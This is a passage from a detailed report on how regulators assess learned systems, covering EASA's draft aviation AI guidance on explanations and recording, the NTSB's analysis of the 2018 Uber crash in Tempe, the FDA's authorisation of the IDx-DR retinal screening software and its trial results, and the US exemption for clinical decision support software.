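EASA's draft also has a single scale for all sectors, while Issue 02 uses the development assurance levels of aircraft and a separate set of software levels for air traffic management. On the new scale, hazards run from H1, involving deaths, to H5, with no effect, and assurance levels run from AL2 to AL6. 120magl gives the example of an automatic taxiing system rated H3, which might need AL3 with rigorous testing and a fallback procedure. Organisations would have to define processes for meeting the specifications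 and document how each system complies, whereas in Issue 02 these were objectives that an applicant "should" meet.

*EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, shows that over-reliance on AI moved from the ethics objectives to the human factors chapter, and users' interaction with AI moved to the explainability chapter. Moving over-reliance makes practical sense because a cockpit evaluation with real pilots can detect it, while an ethics questionnaire completed by the manufacturer probably cannot.

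Issue 03 may later loosen one requirement. mefby reports a proposal to give credit for a "net safety benefit", which could lower a system's assurance level by one step if the system demonstrably makes operations safer overall. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures, and an EASA board would judge each case. The usual hazard assessment counts only the harm a failure could do, so a system gets no credit for preventing accidents, even if it prevents many. But the manufacturer would have to demonstrate the benefit before the system had much service history.

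### Explanations for engineers

Under Issue 02, the applicant first lists everyone other than the user who needs an explanation, then describes what each needs. The explanations should at least strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help find remaining bias, and support the claim that the system has no unintended behaviour. They supplement learning assurance. EASA considers explanations impractical without the confidence that learning assurance provides, but concedes that the W-shaped process may not make the inner workings of a complex network clear enough.

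EASA divides the methods into two groups. Those in the first group describe the network as a whole:

- **Filter visualisation** turns a set of weights into a picture, which may show, for instance, that some neurons respond to edges at a certain angle.
- **Maximally activating inputs** are the images, out of a large collection, to which a given neuron responds most strongly.
- **Generative methods** construct an artificial image that produces such a response.

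The other methods, which include saliency maps, concern a single output. Activation visualisation shows which parts of the network responded to an image. Local approximation replaces the network, near one input x, with a formula simple enough to read:

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Each d is a small change to one feature of the input, and each a shows how strongly that change moves the output. If slightly darkening the runway markings raises a detector's score from 0.90 to 0.93, and darkening the grass by the same amount leaves it at 0.90, the markings get a large coefficient and the grass gets zero. The formula holds only for inputs close to that image. On a snow-covered runway, the same network might depend on different features.

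EASA calls this list "illustrative at this point in time" because it applies mainly to image networks and research is still changing it. The applicant has to identify and document suitable methods, but the list sets no passing standard for how many neurons an engineer should inspect or how closely a saliency map must match what the network actually used. Experiments on chest X-ray networks show that such maps can fail badly. For now, these methods are better suited to finding faults than to certifying that there are none. If a maximally activating image reveals that a "runway" neuron responds to motorways, the engineers have found a fault, but if the images they check look sensible, the rest of the network is still unexamined.

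### Explanations for crews

Pilots need explanations with much less detail, given at the right moment. EASA proposes judging these explanations by five attributes: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity.

Suppose a passenger falls seriously ill during a flight. A machine-learning assistant at Level 1B recommends diverting to airport B, 24 minutes away, although airport A is 17 minutes away. Below the recommendation, the display shows "A: 17 min, crosswind 38 kt, limit 35 kt."

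To be understandable, the explanation must be clear and unambiguous in the context of the pilot's task. A pilot can understand this line at a glance. A display that showed only the network's internal scores, say 0.61 for A and 0.74 for B, would be accurate but wouldn't help the pilot decide.

An explanation is relevant if the pilot can use it to judge whether the recommendation is appropriate. EASA suggests that it could cover the system's goal, the assumptions behind its training, its usual way of reasoning, the circumstances it took into account, any trade-offs it made, and its sources of data. If the explanation shows that the wind figure comes from a report 50 minutes old, and the tower at A has just told the crew that the wind has dropped to 20 knots, the captain can see why the recommendation is out of date.

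The level of abstraction, or amount of detail, in an explanation should depend on the pilot's expertise, the situation and the pilot's general trust in the system. Pilots should be able to adjust it where the system allows. A crew in cruise might want to compare five airports on runway length, weather and hospital access, but would want only one line if an engine were on fire. EASA notes that a user who trusts the system may accept less detail. That may be true, but if trusting users are given less, the pilots most likely to accept a wrong recommendation could also see the least of the reasoning behind it.

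Timeliness also covers the period before the flight. EASA uses the term "latent explainability" for what pilots learn in training and later use to interpret the system's behaviour. The Lion Air crew had none for MCAS because nobody had told them it existed. During a flight, an explanation should come before any action that affects the conduct of the flight. EASA's example is a system that lowers the landing gear, which changes the aircraft's performance and could startle the crew. In an emergency, an explanation may have no benefit until afterwards. The reason for the diversion should come with the recommendation, before the crew turns the aircraft, with further detail available on request.

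Issue 02 explains the first four attributes and suggests ways to comply with them. It has only one sentence on validity, which tells the applicant to ensure that the explanation is valid, and it suggests no method for doing so. If the explanation is false, the other four attributes make matters worse, because a reason is more persuasive when it is clear, relevant and well timed.

In the diversion example, the assistant might have learned to favor B because the airline's past flights usually went there, while a separate program searched the data for a plausible reason and found the crosswind. An engineer can test for this by changing the crosswind at A to 10 knots and running the assistant again. If A still scores 0.61 and B still scores higher, the crosswind did not determine the choice and the explanation was invalid. The engineer would have to repeat the test for many airports and kinds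 of weather, because an explanation that is valid in one case may be invalid in another.

A British project on AI for air traffic control took a different approach. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) concerns the project's digital twin, a detailed simulation of UK airspace in which AI agents direct the traffic. The agents have to show their plans, which the simulation can present as flight strips, the flight summaries controllers already use. The project matched its explanations to several of EASA's objectives and argues that their validity "naturally comes from" assessments in which people judge the agents' planning.

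Those assessments can show that a plan is competent. A controller can also check whether the agent carries out the plan it showed, whereas most explanations of image networks cannot be checked this way. But neither check shows why the agent chose that plan over another. An agent could produce sensible plans using reasoning that would fail in unusual traffic, and an experienced controller who found the plans familiar might be slow to suspect this.

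EASA does not treat trust as the aim of an explanation. A message that the system is malfunctioning should reduce the crew's trust in it. The crew should also have procedures for warnings that the system is outside its operating conditions or that its output is uncertain.

### What the recorder has to keep

After an incident, investigators depend on what the system recorded. Objective EXP-09 in Issue 02 asks the applicant to provide the means to record, and later retrieve, the data needed to explain the system's behaviour and its interaction with the user. EASA distinguishes three uses:

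| Use | Who does it | Example | Crash-protected memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring safe operation | The airline or other operator | How crews use the system | Not needed |
| Continuous safety assessment | The manufacturer | Whether real inputs drift from those assumed in design | Not needed |
| Accident investigation | Official investigators | The sequence of events before a crash | Needed if the system is airborne |

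Recording should start automatically, no later than the system itself, and continue while the system operates. It may stop when the system does or later. If a system handed control back to the pilots five seconds before a crash, a recorder that stopped at the handover would miss those seconds, and investigators would have to reconstruct them from the aircraft's other recorders.

For routine monitoring, the data should show the nature, time and severity of each departure from expected behaviour. Analysts should also be able to use the data to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs during the event, and if possible before it, and to follow trends over longer periods. Objective EXP-08 adds the results of the system's own monitoring. An analyst could then see whether a landing aid had reported low confidence before it gave a wrong position, or had given that position with high confidence.

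After an accident, the record must be good enough to reconstruct the whole sequence of inputs and outputs and identify any unexpected behaviour. It should also show when cooperation between the system and the crew broke down, which may require voice recordings or even images of the crew's actions. If the system is airborne, the data must be stored in a crashworthy memory that searchers can locate and that keeps the data for long periods without power. The applicant must supply the tools and documents needed to convert the data into a form people can analyse.

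These requirements are hard to meet for a system that works on images. At one byte per pixel, Daedalean's six 12-megapixel images per second come to 72 MB per second, or about 6.5 GB for a 90-second approach. A modern flight data recorder commonly stores 1,024 twelve-bit values per second, or about 140 MB for 25 hours of flight. The images from one approach would take up nearly 50 times as much space.

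Compression would help, but the network may respond differently to a compressed image than to the one it received. The designers could instead store only the small crop passed to the second network. But if the first network picked out a river instead of a runway, the crop would show the river, and investigators would not know whether the runway had been visible elsewhere in the image. Under EASA's text, the manufacturer decides what counts as an input.

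Investigators could rerun a frozen network and get the same outputs if they had the exact inputs, the right version of the weights and an equivalent computer. They could then change one thing at a time. A log of outputs alone does not allow this.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel. Aviation rules did not apply, but the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which also investigates air accidents, had much of the data that EASA would require. Its final report, from November 2019, reconstructed how the car's software had classified her.

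| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (by lidar, a laser scanner) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the two predictions above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
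| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's path; braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Warning sounds and the car begins to slow |

This sequence shows that the sensors detected her. Together with Uber's account of the design, it also explains why the software kept predicting her path wrongly. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions. It could not calculate a speed from a single position, so it treated her as stationary even though she was walking steadily across the road.

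A programmed delay explains the last second. To avoid hard braking for false alarms, Uber had the car wait one second between detecting an emergency and responding to it. At 43 miles per hour, the car covered about 19 metres in that second. Both the delay and the discarded positions were design decisions that engineers could find and change.

The log records that the software classified the pedestrian as a vehicle, then as something unknown, then as a bicycle, but not why. The NTSB found part of the reason in the design, which did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. This helps to explain why "pedestrian" never appears in the sequence, but not why the label switched between "vehicle" and "other" several times in about a second.

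The bicycle beside her may have given the laser scanner a confusing outline, the training data may have had too few people pushing bicycles, or her shape in the scan may have been close to the boundary between two classes. All three causes would produce the same log. To choose between them, engineers would have to rerun the classifier on the stored sensor data with changes such as removing the bicycle. If the label then became steady, they would have good evidence that the bicycle mattered, but they would still need to search the training data for the reason the classifier was sensitive to it.

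Uber did a different kind of rerun, feeding the sensor data from the crash to a later version of its software. It reported that this version recognised a pedestrian 88 metres away and began to brake more than four seconds before the time of impact. Uber could do this only because the sensor data had survived. But the two versions differed in several ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the fault in the first.

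The NTSB reached its main conclusions without examining the classifier's internal workings. It gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and criticised Uber's risk assessment and supervision of operators. A camera inside the car had recorded where she was looking, the kind of evidence EASA means by images of the user. Uber also changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changed, which works regardless of why the label changed.

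The timed log was more useful for an investigation than any explanation the classifier might have displayed. But the log does not give the reason for the confusion, so nobody can tell from it whether a person with a pram or in a wheelchair would have caused the same confusion.

### Industry and pilots

The reported objections from industry are mostly about cost. Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* describes concern that compliance could require significant investment, slow development and weaken companies' competitive position. For example, crash-protected storage for camera images would add hardware that needs its own certification. But cost is a weak argument against a requirement unless critics also show that a cheaper record would serve investigators just as well.

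Pilots' organisations worry more about authority. *AI Must Support, Not Replace* (de Vos, January 2026) reports on a joint position paper in which the European Cockpit Association and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations insist that AI should support human decisions, not replace them. The position paper addresses AI in aviation generally, not the wording of NPA 2025-07. EASA shares some of the concern and warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

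The disagreement is sharpest over Level 2B, for which EASA's example is a virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with one human pilot. EASA commissioned a study of smaller flight crews. Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* quotes the pilots' side, which sees the study's final report as a clear sign that the single-pilot concept is not ready and attributes the push for smaller crews to commercial interests. Better explanations would not settle this dispute, because they would not help if the only pilot became too ill to read them.

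Recording could also cause conflict because pilots' unions have long opposed video cameras in cockpits, mainly over privacy and possible misuse of the footage. EASA says only that images may be necessary, but they could be the best evidence of whether a pilot saw a warning.

Aviation professionals more widely have mixed views on AI. In an EASA survey about eight hypothetical uses of AI, the average acceptance was 4.4 out of 7, according to Airport Industry-News' *EASA releases research survey on AI ethics in aviation*. Agence Europe's *EASA identifies several concerns among aviation professionals regarding introduction of AI* reported that about two-thirds of respondents rejected at least one of the uses, and that their concerns included the limits of AI's performance and who would be liable. The survey came out before the NPA, so it does not measure support for the draft.

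## Approving IDx-DR, an autonomous diagnosis, on trial results

Medical regulators have approved far more learned systems than aviation authorities have. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) takes its count from the FDA's public list in December 2025. IDx-DR, a device on that list, was the first in any field of medicine to reach a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. The FDA authorised it in April 2018, mainly on the results of one clinical trial.

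IDx-DR looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes. Early treatment can save a patient's sight, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. With IDx-DR, staff at a family doctor's office take two photographs of each eye and upload them to the company's server. Within minutes the office receives either a result of "more than mild" retinopathy, with advice to see an eye specialist, or a negative result, with advice to come back in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018). If the photographs are too poor, the software gives no result.

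IDx-DR is autonomous only in deciding who needs a specialist. The specialist makes the final diagnosis and chooses the treatment, and so can correct a false alarm, but nobody looks at the photographs of a patient with a negative result. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, the manufacturer accepts contractual liability in place of the clinician, which is unusual, and reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system. The company, now called Digital Diagnostics, sells it as LumineticsCore.

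### From lesions to a referral

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, describe IDx-DR as a system of several algorithms. One checks whether the photographs show the right area and are in focus and properly exposed. Separate detectors then search for the lesions that doctors use to recognise the disease, including microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the vessel walls), haemorrhages, and exudates (fatty deposits from leaking vessels). Most of the detectors are neural networks, which the developers trained on more than a million small patches of retinal images. Another learned algorithm combines the detectors' outputs into a single result for the patient, using a threshold the developers fixed before the trial.

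This design is easier to inspect than one large network. An engineer can check the photograph to see whether the haemorrhage detector has found a real haemorrhage, although the clinic sees only the final result. It is still as hard to explain why the detector responded to that part of the image as it would be with any other neural network.

Abràmoff and colleagues expected the design to reduce racial bias, because the lesions look the same in patients of every ethnic group. They found no significant effect of sex, race or ethnicity on accuracy. But only 198 participants in the main analysis had the disease. If 28% of them were Black, as in the whole analysed group, the sensitivity for Black patients was calculated from about 56 people and has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

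The software raised fewer false alarms in people over 65. The researchers think this is probably because younger people often have a shiny membrane over the retina, which the software can mistake for exudates. They could suggest such a specific cause because they knew what each detector looks for, but the trial did not test this explanation.

### The pivotal trial

Between January and July 2017, Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten primary care practices. IDx paid for the trial, and the FDA advised on its design. To limit the company's influence, an outside firm locked the software before the trial began and kept IDx from accessing the software or the results until the data were final.

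Practice staff who had never photographed an eye operated the system after four hours of training. At the same visit, a certified photographer widened each patient's pupils with eye drops and took stereoscopic photographs that covered more than twice as much of the retina as the system's images. The photographer also took an optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan, which shows the thickness of the retina. Three experienced readers at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center graded the photographs on a standard severity scale, by majority vote and without seeing the software's results. Participants counted as having the disease if they were graded level 35 or above on that scale or had swelling of the macula, the centre of the retina.

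The main analysis included 819 people and used the diagnosis from the photographs:

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software: refer | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Software: negative | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

The raw sensitivity is 173/198 (87.4%), and the raw specificity is 556/621 (89.5%). Partway through the trial, the researchers began recruiting patients with high blood sugar to find enough cases, so they used a statistical model to adjust the specificity. The next table gives the model's estimates, the performance goals, and the lower values that the trial's statistical test had to rule out.

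| Measure | Estimate | 95% confidence interval | Goal | Value to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% | 85% | 75% |
| Specificity | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% | 82.5% | 77.5% |

Abràmoff and colleagues report that the system exceeded both goals. The sensitivity estimate was above the 85% goal, but its confidence interval extends down to 81.8%. The trial is therefore strong evidence that the true sensitivity is above 75%, but only weak evidence that it is above 85%.

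Most of the missed cases were mild. The software caught everyone at level 43 or above. Of the 25 people it missed, 24 were near the bottom of the range that counts as disease and had no macular swelling visible in the photographs, while the other had visible swelling. OCT scans, which are better at revealing swelling, showed it at the centre of the macula in 19 participants, and the software referred 16 of them.

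An almost identical system had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset. A buyer who knew only that figure would expect the system to miss 3 cases in 100 rather than the 13 it missed in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to novice operators, patients who had not been selected for a clear diagnosis, and better reference photographs, which revealed more disease. Daedalean's runway network also did much worse on unfamiliar runways than on frames from its training flights.

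The researchers also cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found only 33%, 34% and 73% of the cases identified by the same grading standard. Those studies involved different patients, so they do not prove that the software is better than a specialist. But many of the people the software is meant for would otherwise have no examination.

### Unusable photographs

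The main analysis covered 819 of the 892 people who completed the trial. Of the 73 left out, 40 had no usable grade from the reading centre and the software rejected the photographs of the other 33, though the FDA's summary divides them slightly differently. Nearly half of the 73 had a clouded lens or one that the graders could not assess, compared with a tenth of those analysed.

Ten of the 33 people whose photographs the software rejected had the disease. If they count as missed, the sensitivity falls to 173/208, or 83%. If the clinic follows the instructions and sends them to a specialist, all ten are correctly referred and the figure rises to 88%. The system's safety therefore depends partly on what the clinic does when the software gives no result. As a worst case, the researchers assumed the software had been wrong about all 40 people without a grade, which gave a sensitivity of 80.7%.

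Getting usable photographs also took effort. About 65% of participants needed only one set, but 24% needed eye drops to widen their pupils.

### What the FDA required

IDx applied on 12 January 2018, and the FDA granted the request on 11 April. Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the FDA's decision summary, which describes the evidence the agency reviewed. Besides the trial, the evidence included a hazard analysis, software requirements, traceability, a list of known faults and a cybersecurity assessment. An aircraft certifier would recognise much of this. In a smaller study, three operators with two cameras photographed 24 people ten times each. For 23 of them, the software gave the same result every time.

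The decision also created a new regulatory category, "retinal diagnostic software device", with conditions that later products in the category must also meet:

- **Software:** full technical documentation, including the algorithms, with a hazard analysis and measures to handle failures.
- **Clinical data:** sensitivity, specificity and predictive values with confidence intervals, under the expected conditions of use, and the variation between users and cameras.
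- **Users:** a training program, and tests of whether it works.
- **Changes:** a protocol that defines which technical changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.
- **Labelling:** instructions, the trial results, and warnings about poor images and about diseases that the device does not detect.

None of these conditions requires an explanation of an individual result. The FDA noted that the software analyses features that matter to retina specialists, so the design may have made reviewers more confident. But a single opaque network with equally good trial results could meet every condition. The server logs each transaction, which would help an investigator establish what the clinic submitted and what it received.

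IDx-DR missed one case in eight, a failure rate that an aircraft certifier would never accept in a critical function. The FDA weighed those failures against the benefit of examining people who would otherwise go unexamined, and reasoned that retinopathy progresses slowly enough for a later screening to catch a missed case. The repeat study suggests that the software would usually give an unchanged eye the same answer, so its errors in two successive years are probably not independent. If they were, it would miss the same person twice only 1.6% of the time. Later screenings help mainly because the disease becomes easier to see as it gets worse. The trial supports this, since nearly all the missed cases were mild.

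The label's warning about other diseases also matters, because patients who take a negative result to mean their eyes are healthy might skip an examination they need. Graders saw a possible sign of glaucoma in 11 participants, and the software gave 6 of them a negative result.

### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and the route to market depends on the class and on whether a similar device already exists. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) examined all 903 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list at the end of August 2024. The table omits two devices that were exempt from the usual submission.

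| Route | When it applies | What the maker must show | AI-enabled devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | A similar device is legally on the market | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to it | 877 |
| De Novo | New type of device with low or moderate risk | The device is safe and effective in its own right | 22 |
| Premarket approval | High risk | Safety and effectiveness, under the strictest review | 2 |

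Some software that advises clinicians falls outside FDA review altogether.

The FDA reviewed IDx-DR through the De Novo route because there was no similar device to compare it with. Once IDx-DR's category existed, rival devices could use the 510(k) route. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists AEYE-DS, another program for detecting diabetic retinopathy, as cleared this way in November 2022.

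The 510(k) route is usually faster. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found a median review time of 151 days for devices cleared in 2024, compared with 372 days for De Novo requests. The comparison device does not have to use machine learning, and about a third of those cited in 2024 did not.

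Critics object that the route does not require new clinical evidence for every device. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) points out that a device may be equivalent to an earlier one that was not rigorously tested either, so small added risks can build up over several generations. This objection is weaker for retinal software, because the conditions attached to IDx-DR's approval require clinical data from every later product. The FDA may ask for much less data in other categories.

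### Changing an approved device

Developers of learned systems often want to retrain them on new data, and a five-month review of each significant change would slow retraining. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve certain changes in advance. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, the plan describes what the manufacturer will change and how it will assess each change.

The maker of a retinal program might want to retrain its haemorrhage detector every year. The plan could require a locked test set of 2,000 patients, a sensitivity no lower than the current version's, and no drop of more than two points in any ethnic group. Only a version that passed could go straight to clinics. As in a good audit, the pass mark must be fixed before anyone sees the score. The plan would not cover a new purpose, such as detecting glaucoma.

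IDx-DR's 2018 change protocol was more limited. It defined which changes would require the company to return to the FDA, but did not approve any of them in advance.

The FDA issued draft guidance on the plans in April 2023 and final guidance in December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024). The current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). Almarie and colleagues found plans in the summaries of only 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024, although most of those devices must have entered review before the final guidance.

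Guidance on the rest of a device's life is less advanced. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft from January 2025, covers risk, data, the user interface and the documents manufacturers should submit. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes it as a "total product lifecycle" approach. An FDA agenda puts the final version on its "B-list" of guidance the agency will publish if resources permit. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that AI was among the priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. The final version does not appear to have come out by early December 2026.

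### What outsiders can check

The public record for IDx-DR is unusually full. Anyone can read the trial's protocol, statistical plan and results, although the source code is secret. For most AI-enabled devices, the public has only a short FDA summary. *Evaluating Transparency in AI/ML Model Characteristics for FDA-Reviewed Medical Devices* (2025) scored the summaries of 1,012 devices on a 17-point scale, with points for reporting details such as the data and the measured performance, and found an average score of 3.3.

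Lin and colleagues read the summaries of 691 devices cleared up to July 2023. Only 24% of the summaries reported sensitivity, 22% reported specificity, and fewer than 5% described the demographics of the test population. The share of devices with test data online rose from 2% before 2021 to 28% afterwards, but the share with results from a safety assessment fell from 37% to 13%.

Windecker and colleagues found a clinical performance study in the public documents of 505 of the 903 devices they reviewed. The documents for 218 devices stated that there had been no study, and those for the other 180 did not make clear whether there had been one. Half of the documents that reported a study did not give its design. Of those that did, almost four-fifths described a retrospective study, which uses data that hospitals have already collected.

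The FDA may have seen a figure that is missing from a public summary, because its reviewers receive a much longer confidential file. These audits therefore measure what a hospital or a patient can check, not how thorough the FDA was. But a hospital cannot use the confidential file when it decides whether a device suits its own patients.

Abulibdeh and colleagues linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial. Just three of those trials had a main outcome that patients would notice, such as death, serious illness or ability to function. The count of 34 is probably too low, because the search relied largely on links from FDA summary pages. Windecker and colleagues had already found 53 devices with prospective or randomised studies on a shorter list. The shortage of evidence about patients' health is harder to dispute. IDx-DR's own trial measured accuracy rather than patients' health.

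Recalls offer a rough check on whether the missing studies matter. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that manufacturers had recalled 60 of 950 devices, some of them many times. Of the 182 recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance. After adjustment for company type, specialty and period of clearance, devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

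Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, returned to the 903 devices and found a similar pattern in the raw figures:

| Clinical study in public documents | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Much of this difference may have other causes. Manufacturers recalled 12% of the products that combine software with hardware, but 2% of those that are software alone. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for this and other factors, the link between missing study information and recalls was weak. The estimated risk was 1.39 times as high, with an interval from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes 1, meaning no difference.

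Many recalls also have nothing to do with what the system learned. Lin and colleagues list faulty locks, a cracked probe handle and grease that left marks on head scans. A program that slowly becomes less accurate might never be recalled, because someone has to notice the decline first.

### A trial that followed the patients

Comparing what happens to patients with and without the software gives stronger evidence. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram in the usual way. In the other, software scored the mammograms for risk, and two radiologists usually read only those with the highest scores.

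The researchers then waited to see which women were diagnosed with cancer before their next screening. These "interval cancers" include tumours that the first screening missed, so the trial did not have to rely on experts' opinions of the same images. Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. In interim results, the radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI.

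The trial tested the software in use, including how radiologists responded to it, which a study of the software alone cannot do. It did not show that fewer women died, as that would take many more years to show. It also does not support removing radiologists, since both groups had them.

For retinopathy, there is randomised evidence on a more modest question, whether autonomous AI helps more patients complete screening. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, a 2026 paper on retinal AI, cites the ACCESS trial, in which an autonomous system raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their screening to 100%. Screening saves sight only if the patients it refers are then treated.

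### London's argument

Neither the mammography trial nor the IDx-DR trial required an explanation of how the networks work. The philosopher Alex John London defends this approach in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood, but doctors use both because they work. Doctors have also adopted treatments that had a convincing rationale but turned out to be useless or harmful.

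London concludes that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, a careful test of a system's accuracy is a better guide than an account of its reasoning. If a hospital chose a less accurate system because it was easier to explain, more of its patients would get the wrong diagnosis. Rudin would reply that an interpretable model is often just as accurate. When it is, London's argument gives no reason to prefer an opaque model.

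*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana and colleagues, describes a more difficult case for London. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One model produced readable rules, including one that said patients with asthma were at lower risk. This was true in the data because hospitals had treated those patients more intensively. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have endangered them. A neural network was more accurate, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned the same pattern, and others like it, without anyone being able to see them.

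Measuring the model's accuracy on stored records would not have exposed the problem, because its prediction was correct for patients who received the usual care. A trial in which the model decided who went home could have exposed it, but only by harming people. London's argument is therefore much stronger for systems tested in actual use than for those tested only on old data. Many AI-enabled devices have only the second kind of test on public record.

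The comparison with drugs also has limits, because an aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, while the accuracy of IDx-DR depends on the patients, the camera and the software version.

The trial's results may not hold for other groups of patients. With the trial's raw sensitivity and specificity, about 73% of referrals are correct if 24% of patients have the disease, as in the trial, but only about 48% are correct in a clinic where 10% have it. The software may also miss more cases if a clinic's patients have milder disease. About half of the trial's cases came from the group with high blood sugar, and the researchers did not adjust the sensitivity for this. Evidence about drugs has the same weakness to some extent. Decades of aspirin use in adults did not reveal that it can contribute to Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness in children.

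The FDA authorised IDx-DR for use with a single camera model, the Topcon NW400. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new trial that the company ran at eight practices in 2023 because it wanted to use a cheaper handheld camera. The new camera takes one picture of each eye instead of two, with less contrast and less of the retina in view. London's standard can be applied to such a change by running another trial. It is harder to apply to small changes, such as an update to a hospital scanner's own software, because nobody can run a trial after each one.

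Some knowledge of the mechanism helps here. Engineers who know that one detector relies on the yellowish colour of exudates know to retest it after a change in colour processing. Similarly, doctors who know that the kidneys remove a drug can lower the dose for a patient with kidney failure without waiting for a trial in such patients.

**Software versions.** The company has changed IDx-DR several times since 2018. Innolitics reports that, for one modified version, the company stated that the changes did not affect clinical performance and referred the FDA to the original trial. This can be reasonable, because engineers can run the old and new versions on the same photographs and review every case where the results differ. They cannot do this for a new camera, which needs new photographs. The old photographs also stop being an independent test if developers use them to choose between versions.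 To prevent this, an outside firm like the one that guarded the 2017 trial could keep the photographs, run each new version itself and tell the company only whether it had passed.

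## Sepsis alerts and the US rule on reviewing the basis of advice

Software that advises clinicians can be exempt from FDA review if a clinician can check the reasons for its advice and it meets three other conditions. Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, which added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the main US law on drugs and devices. The exemption covers some clinical decision support software, which gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient. A program that meets all four conditions is not legally a medical device, so its maker can sell it without clearance or a trial like the one for IDx-DR.

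### The four conditions

The examples in this table come from the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which explains how the agency reads each condition.

| Condition | Meets it | Fails it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a test or sensor | Uses the radiologist's written report | Analyses the scan |
| 2. Displays, analyses or prints medical information | Uses a single potassium result | Uses an electrocardiogram trace |
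| 3. Supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | Ranks treatments for arthritis | Calculates a patient's own insulin dose |
| 4. Lets the professional independently review the basis of a recommendation, so as not to rely mainly on it | Lists treatments for kidney failure and the guideline criteria the patient meets | Suggests follow-up after a mammogram without disclosing which data it used |

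A program that fails any of the first three conditions is a device, however good the explanation of its advice. IDx-DR analyses photographs, so it would be a device even if its maker could explain every weight. The fourth condition matters most for software that works from written records such as diagnoses, laboratory results and prescriptions.

The distinction between a record and a signal is not clear-cut. The FDA regards a single laboratory glucose result as medical information, but repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. Hourly heart rate and oxygen readings also form a pattern, even if the software takes them from the patient's record, while routine vital signs from separate visits generally do not.

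### What the clinician has to see

To satisfy the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers tell clinicians:

- what the software is for, who should use it and on which patients
- which medical information it needs, why that information matters and how good it has to be
- in plain language, how they built and validated the algorithm, including the general approach, the data and the results of clinical studies
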